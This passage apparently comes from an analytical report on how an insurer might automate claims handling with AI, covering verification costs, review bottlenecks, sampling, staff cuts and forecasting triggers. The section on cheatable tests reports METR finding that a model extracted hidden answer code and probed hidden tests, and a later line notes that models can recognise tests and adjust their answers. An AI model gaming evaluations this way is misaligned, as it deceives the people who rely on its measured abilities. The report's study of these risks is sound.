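Checking helps much less with injury claims. Suppose a handler costs $400 a claim, the system costs $5, a check costs $150 and catches 40% of mistakes, redoing a claim costs $400, and a missed mistake costs $20,000. With or without the check, AI then saves money only if it gets more than about 98% of claims right, so the directors do need a forecast. They could also try to make the work easier to check. If the system had to cite the medical record behind each part of its estimate, a check might cost $60 and catch 80% of mistakes. The required accuracy would then fall to about 92%.

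### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In the simpler version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / expertise

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for an investment. Catalini and colleagues treat a long delay as expensive even if the check takes little working time, because somebody remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. In their formula, more expertise makes verification cheaper, but they note that in practice experts' pay may rise faster than their speed. For example, a senior handler who checks claims twice as fast but earns three times as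 much costs more per check.

They then compare the cost to automate with a person's wage, and the cost to verify with a verification budget. This gives four regimes, and the table adds examples from insurance.

| | People can afford to verify the work | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone: reading repair invoices | Runaway risk zone: estimating injuries with a cheap future system |
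| **AI costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone: photographing a damaged car in a customer's garage | Pure tacit zone: deciding which new kinds of insurance to offer |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably verify. Suppose AI can affordably do seven of ten tasks and people can affordably verify five, including four of those seven. The gap is two tasks, but AI can affordably do three tasks that nobody can affordably verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger comes from this second number. They expect it to grow because computing power increases much faster than the time and experience of the people who check.

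Firms may still use AI on those tasks if someone else bears the losses. Suppose no useful check exists, and the insurer bears only $400 of the $2,000 lost on each mistake because most customers with wrongly refused claims give up. The insurer would save money by using the system once it got about 90% of claims right, but if it bore the full loss, the system would have to get more than 98% right. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such losses.

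Their model takes the verification budget as given, but an insurer can calculate its own. At a 90% success rate, a check that catches 95% of mistakes prevents about $186 of losses per claim (0.1 × 0.95 × 1,960), so that is the most it is worth compared with no check. But AI remains cheaper than a handler only if the check costs less than about $25.

### Who will check the work later

People learn to check work largely by doing that work themselves, so a firm that gives all its routine claims to AI may run short of people who can check them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplified model, expertise grows with practice and fades at a steady rate, so in the long run it is proportional to the amount of practice.

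If handlers lost half their practice and expertise faded at 10% a year, their expertise would be about 20% lower after five years, and checking would cost about 25% more. Checking would eventually cost twice as much as it did at the start. Most of the damage would therefore appear after the insurer's five-year plan had ended, when the directors who made the plan might have left.

The insurer can pay to prevent this by having trainees settle some claims from scratch. At 90% success with the strong check, a claim costs $23 with AI and $40 with a handler, so each claim given to a trainee costs about $17 extra. Giving trainees 5% of claims would add less than $1 to the average cost of a claim. Catalini and colleagues also think AI could create realistic practice cases, though they offer no evidence of how much expertise people would gain from them.

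Experienced handlers face a different problem, because each mistake they correct becomes training data that helps automate their own work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The insurer mostly benefits, provided it keeps the corrections itself.

These results depend heavily on assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take wages and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people practise less as AI takes over more tasks. They have not calibrated the model to data, so an insurer can't use it to predict when verification will become the bottleneck or how serious the shortage will be. The study is a working paper, according to *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) from MIT Sloan, where Catalini works.

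The assumption about feedback delay is also too pessimistic for injury claims, because the insurer can test a system on claims it has already closed instead of waiting for new injuries to heal.

### When output grows faster than review

Software companies offer the best evidence so far of what happens when AI produces more work than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it.

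The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11).

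Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. They reasonably treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may find the change harder.

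In the same study, spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. A given task may get cheaper while firms spend more because they give AI longer tasks. If the insurer's running cost rose from $1 to $10 a claim, the threshold with the strong check would rise from 78% to 84%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that much of the gain from AI disappears before software reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI coding tools saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first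 three months did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a single production stage that depends equally on both, 2.8 times as much AI output would raise finished output by only 24%, and unlimited AI output would raise it by 26%. The estimate comes from software and may not apply to insurance. Releases can also lag for reasons other than review, such as a lack of customers for another app.

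Evidence from public code projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among a highly automated group called "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

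Checking AI's work may also take longer than checking a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. The insurer should therefore time its checks during the pilot and include some busy weeks.

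### Reviewers who are tired or too trusting

At a 90% success rate, the system is cheaper than a handler only if the check catches at least 86% of its mistakes. A handler who must check twice as many claims in a day could easily catch fewer.

At the software company, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, and He and colleagues did not measure how many faults reviewers missed. But they cite earlier research warning that people rely too much on automation when they cannot keep up with supervising it.

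A better system could make this worse, because a handler who has approved 200 correct decisions in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. Suppose the system's success rate rises from 90% to 95%, but handlers come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes, down from 95%. The average cost of a claim then rises from $23 to $60.

The insurer can measure the handlers' catch rate by planting mistakes among the claims they check. If they catch 95 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 89% and 98%, which is high enough. The planted mistakes should resemble the system's real ones, because catching an obvious mistake, such as a $900,000 payment for a broken mirror, is little evidence that handlers would catch a realistic one.

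### Checking a sample

Once a system makes few mistakes, the insurer may prefer to check a random sample. If 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 random checks would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So if 300 checks find no mistakes, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At $8 each, the checks cost $2,400, or 24 cents a claim if the insurer settles 10,000 claims.

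Without a check on every claim, the system costs less than a handler if it is wrong on less than about 1.95% of claims. A sample of about 150 claims with no mistakes is enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold. Two mistakes in a sample of 300 would not be enough, because the true rate could then be as high as 2.1%.

These calculations assume that the checker finds every mistake in the sample. If checkers catch only half of the mistakes, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 2%, and the insurer cannot be confident that the system pays for itself. Having two senior handlers examine each sampled claim separately is therefore worth the expense, though the insurer could not afford this for every claim.

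A sample can also miss a problem that affects few claims. If motorcycles account for 2% of claims and the system gets a tenth of those wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of the mistakes. The insurer should sample unusual kinds of claims more heavily, and repeat the sampling when the supplier changes the model.

Sampling is least useful for rare disasters. A mistake that costs $1 million and happens once in 10,000 claims adds an average of $100 per claim, more than twice what a handler costs. To rule out that error rate, the insurer would need to check about 30,000 claims and find no such mistake. It would do better to require a person's approval before the system makes a large payment or refuses a serious injury claim.

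### Tests that a model can cheat

An automatic check costs almost nothing to run, but a model may find a way to pass it without doing the work. METR (2026) found this when measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

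| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress, so the scoring rule alone could change a forecast by that much. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible choice for an employer, who wants the work done. But this rule could understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

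The insurer's test claims have the same weakness. A closed file may include the final payment in a later letter or a bank record, and a system that finds that payment will appear to assess claims perfectly. The insurer should remove everything dated after the decision and have someone read the system's working for a sample of claims. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the insurer should state which sources the system may use.

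### Letting AI check AI

The insurer could instead have a second AI system check the first. Suppose this costs 50 cents a claim and catches 90% of mistakes. The AI would then be worth deploying at success rates above about 84%, without any routine human checking. But if both systems misread the same policy clause, the second will approve the first one's mistakes. If half of the first system's mistakes are of this kind, the checker catches only 45% of all mistakes, and the threshold rises to about 97%. Adding more checkers with the same weakness cannot raise the catch rate above 50%.

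Catalini and colleagues think such shared errors make AI checking misleading, because more work passes the checks while its real quality falls. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini said AI checking creates a false sense of confidence. The risk is plausible, since many AI models learn from similar data, but Catalini and colleagues assumed the penalty for shared errors in their model and did not measure it.

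The insurer can test the checker on old claims whose correct answers it knows. It should count how many of the first system's mistakes the checker catches, and ignore the checker's overall accuracy. If the first system is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves everything is also right 95% of the time, but catches no mistakes. Simple programs can help too, such as a rule that blocks any payment above the policy limit, because the rule doesn't depend on how a language model reads the policy.

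Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provide some evidence that AI reviewers can find real faults. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

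The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers also pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, so on these two papers they did not share all of the agents' blind spots. The agents failed mainly because they did not act on the criticism. They added caveats to weak findings, stuck with unpromising approaches and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

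The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second model gave similar results on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues used the original authors as reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Careful reviewing took the authors days, which is practical for a research project but not for a motor claim.

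The formula assumes that somebody fixes every mistake the check finds, which is reasonable if a handler redoes the claim for $40. Sending a rejected claim back to the AI would cost only a dollar, but if the AI responds to criticism by adding caveats, it may return the same wrong decision with a longer explanation. The insurer should send rejected claims to handlers until tests on old claims show that the AI can correct its own mistakes.

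## Staff cuts made on a forecast, and pressure from competitors

Sending rejected claims back to handlers works only if the insurer still employs enough handlers. Some firms have cut staff because of what they expected AI to do, and then had to hire again. A competitor that automates first can push a cautious firm into the same mistake, although the competitor may be gaining a real advantage.

### Why dismissals are hard to undo

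Suppose a handler costs $80,000 a year. If the insurer keeps the handler for a year while it finds out whether a system works, and it does, the insurer has wasted $80,000. If it dismisses the handler and the system fails, it must recruit and train a replacement and pay for the newcomer's mistakes, at a cost of, say, $200,000 after subtracting the wages saved. Dismissing the handler now is then better than waiting a year only if the system has more than a 71% chance of working (200/280). If the insurer could rehire the same handler for $40,000, the threshold would be 33% (40/120). These figures are invented, but they show that the cost of reversal matters as much as the forecast.

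Reversing the cuts is expensive partly because handlers do work that nobody has written down. In KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester says that companies replacing people with AI often miss "invisible work", such as building trust within a team. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly* describes a survey in which the staffing firm Robert Half asked managers why they had rehired for roles cut because of AI. About 40% named knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 38% said the work needed more human checking than expected, and 35% said the productivity gains were smaller than expected.

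The people who return may also cost more. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return* reports a survey for SHL, a company that sells employment tests. Nearly half of the US workers surveyed said they would want a significant pay rise to go back to an employer that had laid them off, 43% would want written job guarantees, and only 6.6% would refuse outright. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that Forrester expects employers to avoid this cost by quietly refilling many of the jobs offshore or at lower pay. That would save wages, but a new handler in another country would not know which local garages overcharge.

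The insurer also needs a reserve of people in case the system gets worse. In the motor claims example, checking a claim takes a fifth as much work as settling it by hand. If the system gets 90% of claims right and the check catches 95% of mistakes, the work that once took 400 handlers takes about 118 (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.295). If a supplier's update lowered the success rate to 80%, the insurer would need about 156. A department that had cut its staff to 118 would be short of 38 experienced people and could not train them in a week.

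### Attrition, hiring freezes and retraining

An insurer can shrink without dismissing anyone. If it starts with 400 claims handlers, and each year 10% of those remaining leave and are not replaced, it will have 324 after two years and 236 after five. It can stop shrinking at any time by hiring again. However, it doesn't choose who leaves, and the best handlers may find other jobs first.

A complete hiring freeze also ends the supply of trainees who would later check the AI's work. Hiring ten trainees a year instead would leave the department with about 277 people after five years, 31% fewer than now. That decline would be slow if capable agents arrive in 2028, since the insurer would still be paying more than 300 people while a rival might need half as many.

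If the insurer retrains handlers to check AI output and build test claims, it keeps their knowledge but saves no wages until some of them leave or take over other work. It may still get more from the system than it would after layoffs. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of employee reviews and of the AI investments and layoffs that US public companies announced over five years. Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their company announced AI layoffs, and firms whose staff viewed AI more favourably tended to be more productive.

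Ma concludes that such layoffs undermine the gains from AI. The link with productivity is a correlation, and staff at a struggling company may dislike AI because they dislike management's decisions in general. But layoffs could plausibly undermine the gains in claims handling, where the insurer depends on handlers to correct the system's mistakes. A handler who expects those corrections to lead to a colleague losing their job has little reason to make them carefully.

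### What happened at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union disputed this. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

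In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologised to the employees. They could stay in their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy.

The bank could undo its mistake cheaply because it acted within weeks, before the staff had left. The mistake was also easy to notice, since unanswered calls pile up immediately. An insurer that dismissed its injury specialists might not discover its mistake until the courts had ruled on the claims.

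Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most cited case, and many accounts of it are misleading. In 2024 Klarna said a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Gizmodo reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said cost seemed to have been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality.

 

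Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* reports that Klarna still expected to shrink through attrition, and that it was testing flexible remote workers who would eventually replace its outsourced agents. By early 2026 Klarna itself estimated that its AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, though this figure measures work done, not jobs cut. Still, the overall reduction appears to have held even though Klarna changed how it served some customers.

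Reports differ on how far Klarna shrank. Gizmodo says it fell from 3,800 employees to 2,000 by 2024, while Maginative says it started at 5,000 and was aiming for 2,000. Fortune reports a drop of more than a thousand, which fits Maginative's account better. Klarna relied on employees leaving voluntarily, so it had few dismissals to reverse.

Ford is often cited alongside Klarna as a company that rehired people whom AI had replaced. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. But IBTimes UK points out that Ford has not said it had dismissed all of them because of AI. The case is stronger evidence that AI tools need experienced people working with them than that Ford regretted layoffs.

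### How many firms cut too early

Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), a survey of 300 American HR managers, found that 23% of companies that had made layoffs based them on general assumptions about AI rather than an analysis of particular roles. Orgvue sells software for such analysis, so it benefits from this finding.

A Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion also suggests that firms did not wait for AI to prove itself before cutting staff. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of those that had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, and that companies with high returns on AI had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with low or negative returns. If firms had waited, those with high returns should have cut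 more. However, the survey was taken at one moment, so it would miss any returns that came after the cuts.

Managers may also overestimate what AI has already done. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that the executives perceived larger productivity gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied. The researchers think revenue may lag behind the gains. An insurer that cut staff in line with the perceived gains would be relying on revenue to catch up.

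Estimates of how often firms reverse such cuts vary widely:

- Robert Half found that 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI and later rehired for it.
- Orgvue also reports 32%, but as a share of only those organisations that had made redundancies to save money with AI.
- Careerminds, an outplacement company, surveyed 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs. About 68% of organisations with AI layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Nearly a third said that rehiring cost more than the cuts had saved, The HR Digest adds.
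- In SHL's survey, nearly one in five US workers said that AI had cost them a job and that the employer had then asked them back.

The last figure cannot be right for the whole workforce. One in five of the roughly 125 million US jobs would be 25 million, more than a hundred times the AI job cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted since 2023. Challenger counts only announced cuts, so it must miss many, but it is very unlikely to miss 99% of them. The other surveys come from companies that sell staffing or planning services, and none follows a set of firms over time. They show that reversals happen often enough to plan for, but they don't establish how often the insurer should expect one.

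### When AI is only the stated reason

Competitors' staff cuts may have other causes even when reports attribute them to AI. Challenger counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28% of these cuts to AI and a third to economic conditions, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) puts the AI total at 20,992, more than 16 times October's.

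A few large announcements can move the count, and some cover several years, so a 16-fold rise in a month does not mean that AI became 16 times as capable. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. The insurer Allstate has also announced an AI efficiency programme that includes staff reductions, and its competitors will notice.

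Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In a December 2025 Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble, according to People Managing People. In Orgvue's survey, 69% of HR leaders said their organisation was using AI to justify a broader range of changes. Sam Altman has called the practice "AI washing", though he added that AI does displace some workers. Microsoft and Meta say they cut jobs partly to free up cash for AI spending, so a claims manager can't judge from those cuts whether AI can do the work.

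In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, 44% of executives named some role or responsibility that AI would replace to some degree. A firm can make such changes without dismissing anyone, but Fortune (2026) misreported the result as 44% of firms planning AI-related job cuts.

### How a rival changes the choice

A cautious firm can still lose business to a real competitor. In Tewari's example, a firm with a low-modularity system gets 0.117 from a pilot and −0.098 from deploying now. Suppose two insurers face this choice, and if only one deploys now, it takes customers worth 0.25 from the one that runs a pilot. The 0.25 is an assumption, equal to about $6 million if installation costs $50 million.

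| | Rival runs a pilot | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurer runs a pilot** | Both get 0.117 | Insurer gets −0.133, rival gets 0.152 |
| **Insurer deploys** | Insurer gets 0.152, rival gets −0.133 | Both get −0.098 |

The insurer does better by deploying whether the rival runs a pilot (0.152 against 0.117) or deploys (−0.098 against −0.133). The rival reasons the same way, so both deploy and lose money, although each would have gained if both had run pilots. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better forecasts of AI would not help, because each insurer already knows the payoffs.

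The result depends on the size of the assumed transfer. Deploying is the better choice in both columns only if the transfer exceeds 0.215, the difference between 0.117 and −0.098. If half of the customers soon switched back, the transfer would fall to 0.125 and both insurers should run pilots. The race would continue only if the early deployer kept at least 86% of the value it took.

The gain to the first mover may also differ from the loss to the follower:

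| Gain from deploying alone | Loss from piloting while the rival deploys | What the insurers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Both deploy |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | Both run pilots |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | One deploys and the other runs a pilot |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Both run pilots, or both deploy out of fear |

The third row could arise if the follower copied the first mover's system and won back most of its lost business, while the first mover kept the customers who were new to both. The fourth could arise if the first mover had to cut its prices to win customers. In that case, each insurer should run a pilot if it expects the other to run one. A false rumour that the rival has deployed could then start a race that neither wants.

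Motor insurance customers can usually change insurers when their policies expire, so keeping 86% of the value seems difficult once a rival offers similar prices and service. It would be easier where customers sign long contracts.

### A model of firms automating too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In the paper's model, workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. A firm that automates keeps all its savings but bears only part of the lost sales.

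Let s be the saving from automating one task, ℓ the spending the industry loses as a result, N the number of firms, and k how quickly automation becomes harder as a firm does more of it. Each firm automates a share of its work equal to

(s − ℓ/N)/k

whereas the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k

as long as both shares lie between 0 and 1. With seven firms, a wage of 1, k = 1, s = 0.70 and ℓ = 0.35, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, but 35% would be best for them jointly. Automation then adds only 0.016 per task to each firm's profit, against 0.061 if they all held back. A monopoly would stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself.

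Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms would not keep promises to limit automation, since each gains by automating no matter what the others do. More retraining would reduce the excess automation, and if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. In the model, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess completely.

The mechanism is probably weak for one insurer. The lost spending depends on the share of income that workers spend on their own industry's product, which is 50% in the example. If claims handlers spent 5% of their income on insurance, ℓ would fall to 0.035, and the seven insurers would automate only three percentage points too much. The argument is more relevant to an economy in which many industries cut staff together. The model also doesn't test whether the AI works, because it assumes that automated tasks produce the same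 output as tasks done by people.

### The case for moving first

Some advantages of deploying early could last. Tewari lists access to customers, rights to data, distribution, influence over standards, and first pick of the few people who can install these systems. His model doesn't include competitors, but he allows for them by subtracting a cost of delay from the value of a pilot. If that cost were 0.25, the modularity above which deploying beats a pilot would fall from about 0.48 to 0.15, so even an insurer with a fairly inflexible system should deploy.

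Klarna's experience also supports moving early. The company made a mistake, corrected it in public and still ended up with a system that, by its own account, did more work than before. A cautious competitor would have avoided the embarrassment but might have learned less. In the insurer's illustrative payoffs, full commitment is worth $25 million more than the staged plan if office automation arrives alone.

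There is little evidence that cutting staff first gives a company a large advantage. Ma found that share prices barely moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs. If investors expected early cutters to pull ahead for years, prices should have risen on average, unless investors also read layoffs as a sign of weak sales. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block's shares jumped on the news, but that doesn't show that the remaining staff can do the work.

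Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains from AI were associated mainly with better products and with reaching customers more effectively. They found no robust link between the gains and cutting labour costs, though cutting these costs mattered somewhat more at large firms. Gartner likewise found the highest gains at companies that used AI to make their workers more productive. A firm may therefore gain an early lead by using AI well, which it can do before dismissing anyone.

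The insurer can match most of a rival's savings and still keep a reserve. At 90% success with the strong check, a motor claim costs $23 with AI and $40 without it. Keeping 38 spare handlers at $80,000 each costs about $3 million a year, or just under $4 a claim if the department settles 800,000 claims. That would bring the insurer's cost to about $27 a claim. A rival without a reserve could undercut the insurer by $4, but if an update made the rival's system worse, the rival would have to find 38 experienced handlers at once.

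## Signals for changing course, and how AI developers use them

A reserve of handlers protects the insurer if its system gets worse, but not if the insurer starts preparing too late. The directors therefore also need triggers, which are observations, chosen in advance, that start either a specified change of plan or a review of the plan.

### When to start preparing

Suppose the directors want to hand whole motor claims to agents once AI has an 80% time horizon of 40 hours, meaning that it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person that long. They need 12 months to prepare, so they should start when the horizon is 12 months short of 40 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, they can find that point from

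trigger level = target level × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so the insurer should start when the horizon reaches 5 hours, an eighth of the target. The table also includes doubling times of seven months, which METR first estimated, and 89 days, from its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
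|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 hours | 14 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours | 5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 24 months | 3.7 hours | 38 minutes | 8 minutes |

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in early 2026. With a 12-month lead time, a director who believed the horizon doubled every 89 days should already have acted. A director who believed it doubled every four months had about six weeks left, and one who believed it doubled every seven months could wait until early 2027. But an insurer that needed two years to prepare should already have started at any of the three rates.

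The insurer could shorten its lead time by putting its records in order now, which would let it see more evidence before it commits. At four months per doubling, cutting the lead time from 12 months to 6 raises the trigger from 5 hours to 14 hours.

The formula depends on accurate measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would move a 5-hour trigger only to between 4 and 6 hours. However, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Mythos Preview's estimated 4-hour horizon could then be anything from 1.7 to 9 hours, so the directors couldn't tell whether it had passed a 5-hour trigger.

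Projecting a steady doubling time also means assuming that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A growth rate that includes the easier stretch may overstate the speed of later progress. The directors should give more weight to the rate among models that have already passed 30 minutes.

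### From METR's tasks to the insurer's claims

METR's horizon could be accurate and still mislead the insurer. Naam finds that in real work, AI could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of this gap was expected, because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR uses to measure task length.

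The insurer's target should depend on the size of the gap. Suppose a small motor claim takes a handler an hour. If the gap for claims were also 33 times, that hour would correspond to 33 hours on METR's scale, so a 40-hour target would be sensible. If the gap were only five times, the target would be 5 hours, and at four months per doubling the insurer should have begun when the horizon was 38 minutes. The directors can't tell from METR's chart which gap applies to claims.

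METR has begun to measure more of the work that its earlier tasks left out. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The insurer's injury claims probably have more in common with these tasks than with coding, so a trigger based on coding would tend to go off too early for those claims.

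### Choosing what to watch

The directors could watch public benchmarks, their own tests, the cost of work they accept, or employment figures. Signals that give more warning tend to be less informative about the insurer's own claims.

| Signal | Warning it gives | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | The most, often before a product exists | Developers can train on the test or enter a specially tuned model |
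| Private tests on old claims | Some, from the day the insurer can try a model | Staff or suppliers can leak the answers |
| Cost per accepted claim | Little, since the system must already be in use | Managers can accept more doubtful work |
| Labour data | Almost none, since other firms have already acted | Employers can misstate why they cut jobs |

Sarma and colleagues describe several ways in which public scores can be unreliable. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released. Independent testers often get lower scores than developers report. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes work in which OpenAI acknowledges that models can also recognise a test and adjust their answers to score better.

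The insurer's private test is harder for a developer to cheat, as long as the supplier never sees the answers. Chance is a bigger problem. If a model gets 85% of 200 old claims right, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 90%. Suppose the trigger is a score of 80% and the insurer tries ten models that would each get only 75% right in the long run. Each has about a 6% chance of reaching 80% by luck, so there is nearly an even chance that at least one does. If a model passes, the insurer should retest it on a fresh set of claims.

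Cost per accepted claim seems the most practical measure because it combines price and quality, but it can fall when the work gets worse. In the motor claims example, the insurer pays $9 to run the system and check a claim. If the system gets 85% right and the check catches 95% of mistakes, the insurer accepts about 86% of its decisions, at $10.50 each. If tired handlers catch only half of the mistakes, the insurer accepts 92.5% of decisions and the cost falls to $9.73 each. But the average cost per claim, including losses from missed mistakes, rises from $30 to $162. The insurer should add those losses to the measure, and it can estimate them by planting mistakes and counting how many the handlers miss.

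Labour data come too late to help the insurer decide when to deploy, but they are more useful for deciding whether to let experienced handlers go. If other insurers are dismissing handlers, replacements may be easy to find for a while, but if those insurers have stopped training new ones, replacements will eventually run out.

### Matching the signal to the decision

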